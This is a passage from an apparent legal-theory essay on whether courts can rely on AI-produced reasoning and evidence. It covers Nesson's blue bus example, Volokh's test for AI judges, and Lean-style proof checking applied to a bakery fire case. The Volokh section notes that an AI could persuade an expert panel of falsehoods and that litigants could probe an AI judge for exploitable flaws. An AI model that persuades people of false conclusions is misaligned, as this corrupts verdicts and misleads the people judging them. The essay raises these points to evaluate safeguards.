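Charles Nesson's *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) argues that courts want the public to treat a verdict as a statement about what happened, not merely about the evidence. In his best-known example, a blue bus forces a driver off the road at night. One company runs 80% of the blue buses in the area, and there is no other evidence. The company is probably responsible, but courts would traditionally reject the claim. Nesson argues that this is because the public would see a verdict against the company as a bet. After an ordinary trial, outsiders cannot calculate the odds, so they defer to the jurors who heard all the evidence.

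On Nesson's view, a verdict based on the reconstruction could be acceptable as long as the public assumed that the jurors had understood it. If a juror then told a reporter that none of them had understood it, the verdict would look like a bet on a computer program. Nesson explains what public confidence depends on, but the public can also be confident in a false verdict.

Re expects AI to weaken that confidence. He argues that legal reasoning has authority partly because good legal writing is scarce, and that if persuasive reasoning is everywhere, "there might as well be none at all". When anyone can produce a polished opinion for either side, he predicts, people will stop reading opinions and judge a decision by who made it, which groups welcome it and its likely consequences.

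Re offers this as a thought experiment and describes two other possibilities. Equally capable AI advocates might make the right answer clear to everyone, or each political camp might find its own side's opinions irresistible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment gives some support to his prediction of distrust, since people who saw the chatbot's instructions were only half as persuaded. But his prediction seems more plausible for appeals, where the dispute is often about legal reasoning itself, than for trials. Trial evidence such as a meter reading is still good evidence when everyone knows that an AI wrote the speech about it.

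Re describes a common belief that a court must itself give an acceptable justification for its decision, even if someone else could supply one. He imagines requiring a validated AI tool to write a dissent from every judicial opinion to expose weak reasoning. Judges might also give up AI writing tools to keep the authority that comes from writing their own opinions.

The tribunal has its own complaint, because a judge who cannot follow the reconstruction cannot honestly adopt it as a reason. But the judge could honestly write that the program found the origin of 196 out of 200 test fires, that the bakery fire resembled those fires, and that the evidence showed the door was shut. A juror could reach a verdict for the same reasons without pretending to understand the calculations.

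### Judging a tribunal by its results

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) would judge a decision-maker by its output and not by how it reasons. He was defending AI judges, but his standard could also apply to human jurors who rely on an argument they cannot follow. He proposes having an AI and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them and decide which were persuasive. Volokh chooses persuasion as the test because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer to a legal question. For questions of fact, he would test with cases where the truth is known, for instance because conclusive evidence emerged later.

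Persuading a panel is a poor test for a superhuman AI, because an AI that could convince the panel of something false would also pass. Volokh trusts retired judges to recognise manipulation, but the magistrate judges who rejected a plainly bad argument about damages still gave lower awards after considering it. He also concedes that when an opinion relies on predictions about a new rule's effects, the panel's approval may reflect only the panel's own errors.

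His test for questions of fact is much better. Suppose juries that may rely on such reconstructions get 95 of 100 test cases right, and juries that hear only evidence they can follow get 80 right. Excluding the reconstructions would then cause 15 more wrong verdicts in every 100 cases, which is a lot to accept so that jurors can follow the evidence.

However, Volokh warns that litigants could run an AI judge on thousands of versions of a case to find wording that exploits a flaw in the AI. A party could search for flaws in a fire program in the same way, so the program might do worse in court than on test cases not chosen to mislead it.

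Volokh compares accepting an AI judge to promoting a junior lawyer to partner, after which the firm no longer reviews every piece of work. That might satisfy the public, which cares about how often courts are wrong, but an owner whose case may be one of the five the jury gets wrong also needs a way to challenge the result in that case.

### What a proof checker could settle

Mathematicians have accepted a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library,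 Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept this proof. The core of Lean is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, and eloquence has no effect on it. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but it is short enough to read. An unreadable proof may also become shorter later. A 76,000-line version, less than 1% of the original length, appeared within a week. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed this version too.

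Programs could check parts of a legal argument in a similar way, as the table shows for the bakery case.

| Part of the argument | What a program could confirm | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fire reconstruction | The calculations follow from the inputs | Whether the door was shut, and whether the equations describe real fires well enough |
| Deadline for suing | The owner sued within three years of a given date | When the owner should reasonably have discovered the fault |
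| Earlier cases | The quotations are accurate | Whether an earlier case is similar enough to follow |
| Testimony | A witness's times match the electricity readings | Whether the witness is honest |
| Probability of guilt or fault | The arithmetic is right | Which probabilities to start from |

A theorem also stays proved whatever anyone discovers later, but one new fact can overturn a good legal argument. A program could confirm that the refrigerator stopped drawing power an hour before the fire, but not that the advocates had told the jury everything relevant, such as the earlier nights when it had cut out.

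In a legal argument, unlike a mathematical proof, uncertainty also accumulates with each assumption. Suppose the reconstruction needs fourteen independent assumptions to be true, and each is 95% likely. Jurors might reasonably accept each one, but the chance that all fourteen are true is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. The argument would therefore not show that its conclusion is more likely than not, even if a computer had verified every calculation.

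A court could require the manufacturer to submit its calculations in a form that a computer can check, with a list of every assumption and how much the result depends on each one. The owner could then challenge the assumptions, and the jurors could decide whether the door was shut without judging the mathematics. But if the result depended on thousands of assumptions, the jurors would be no better able to assess the list than the calculations.
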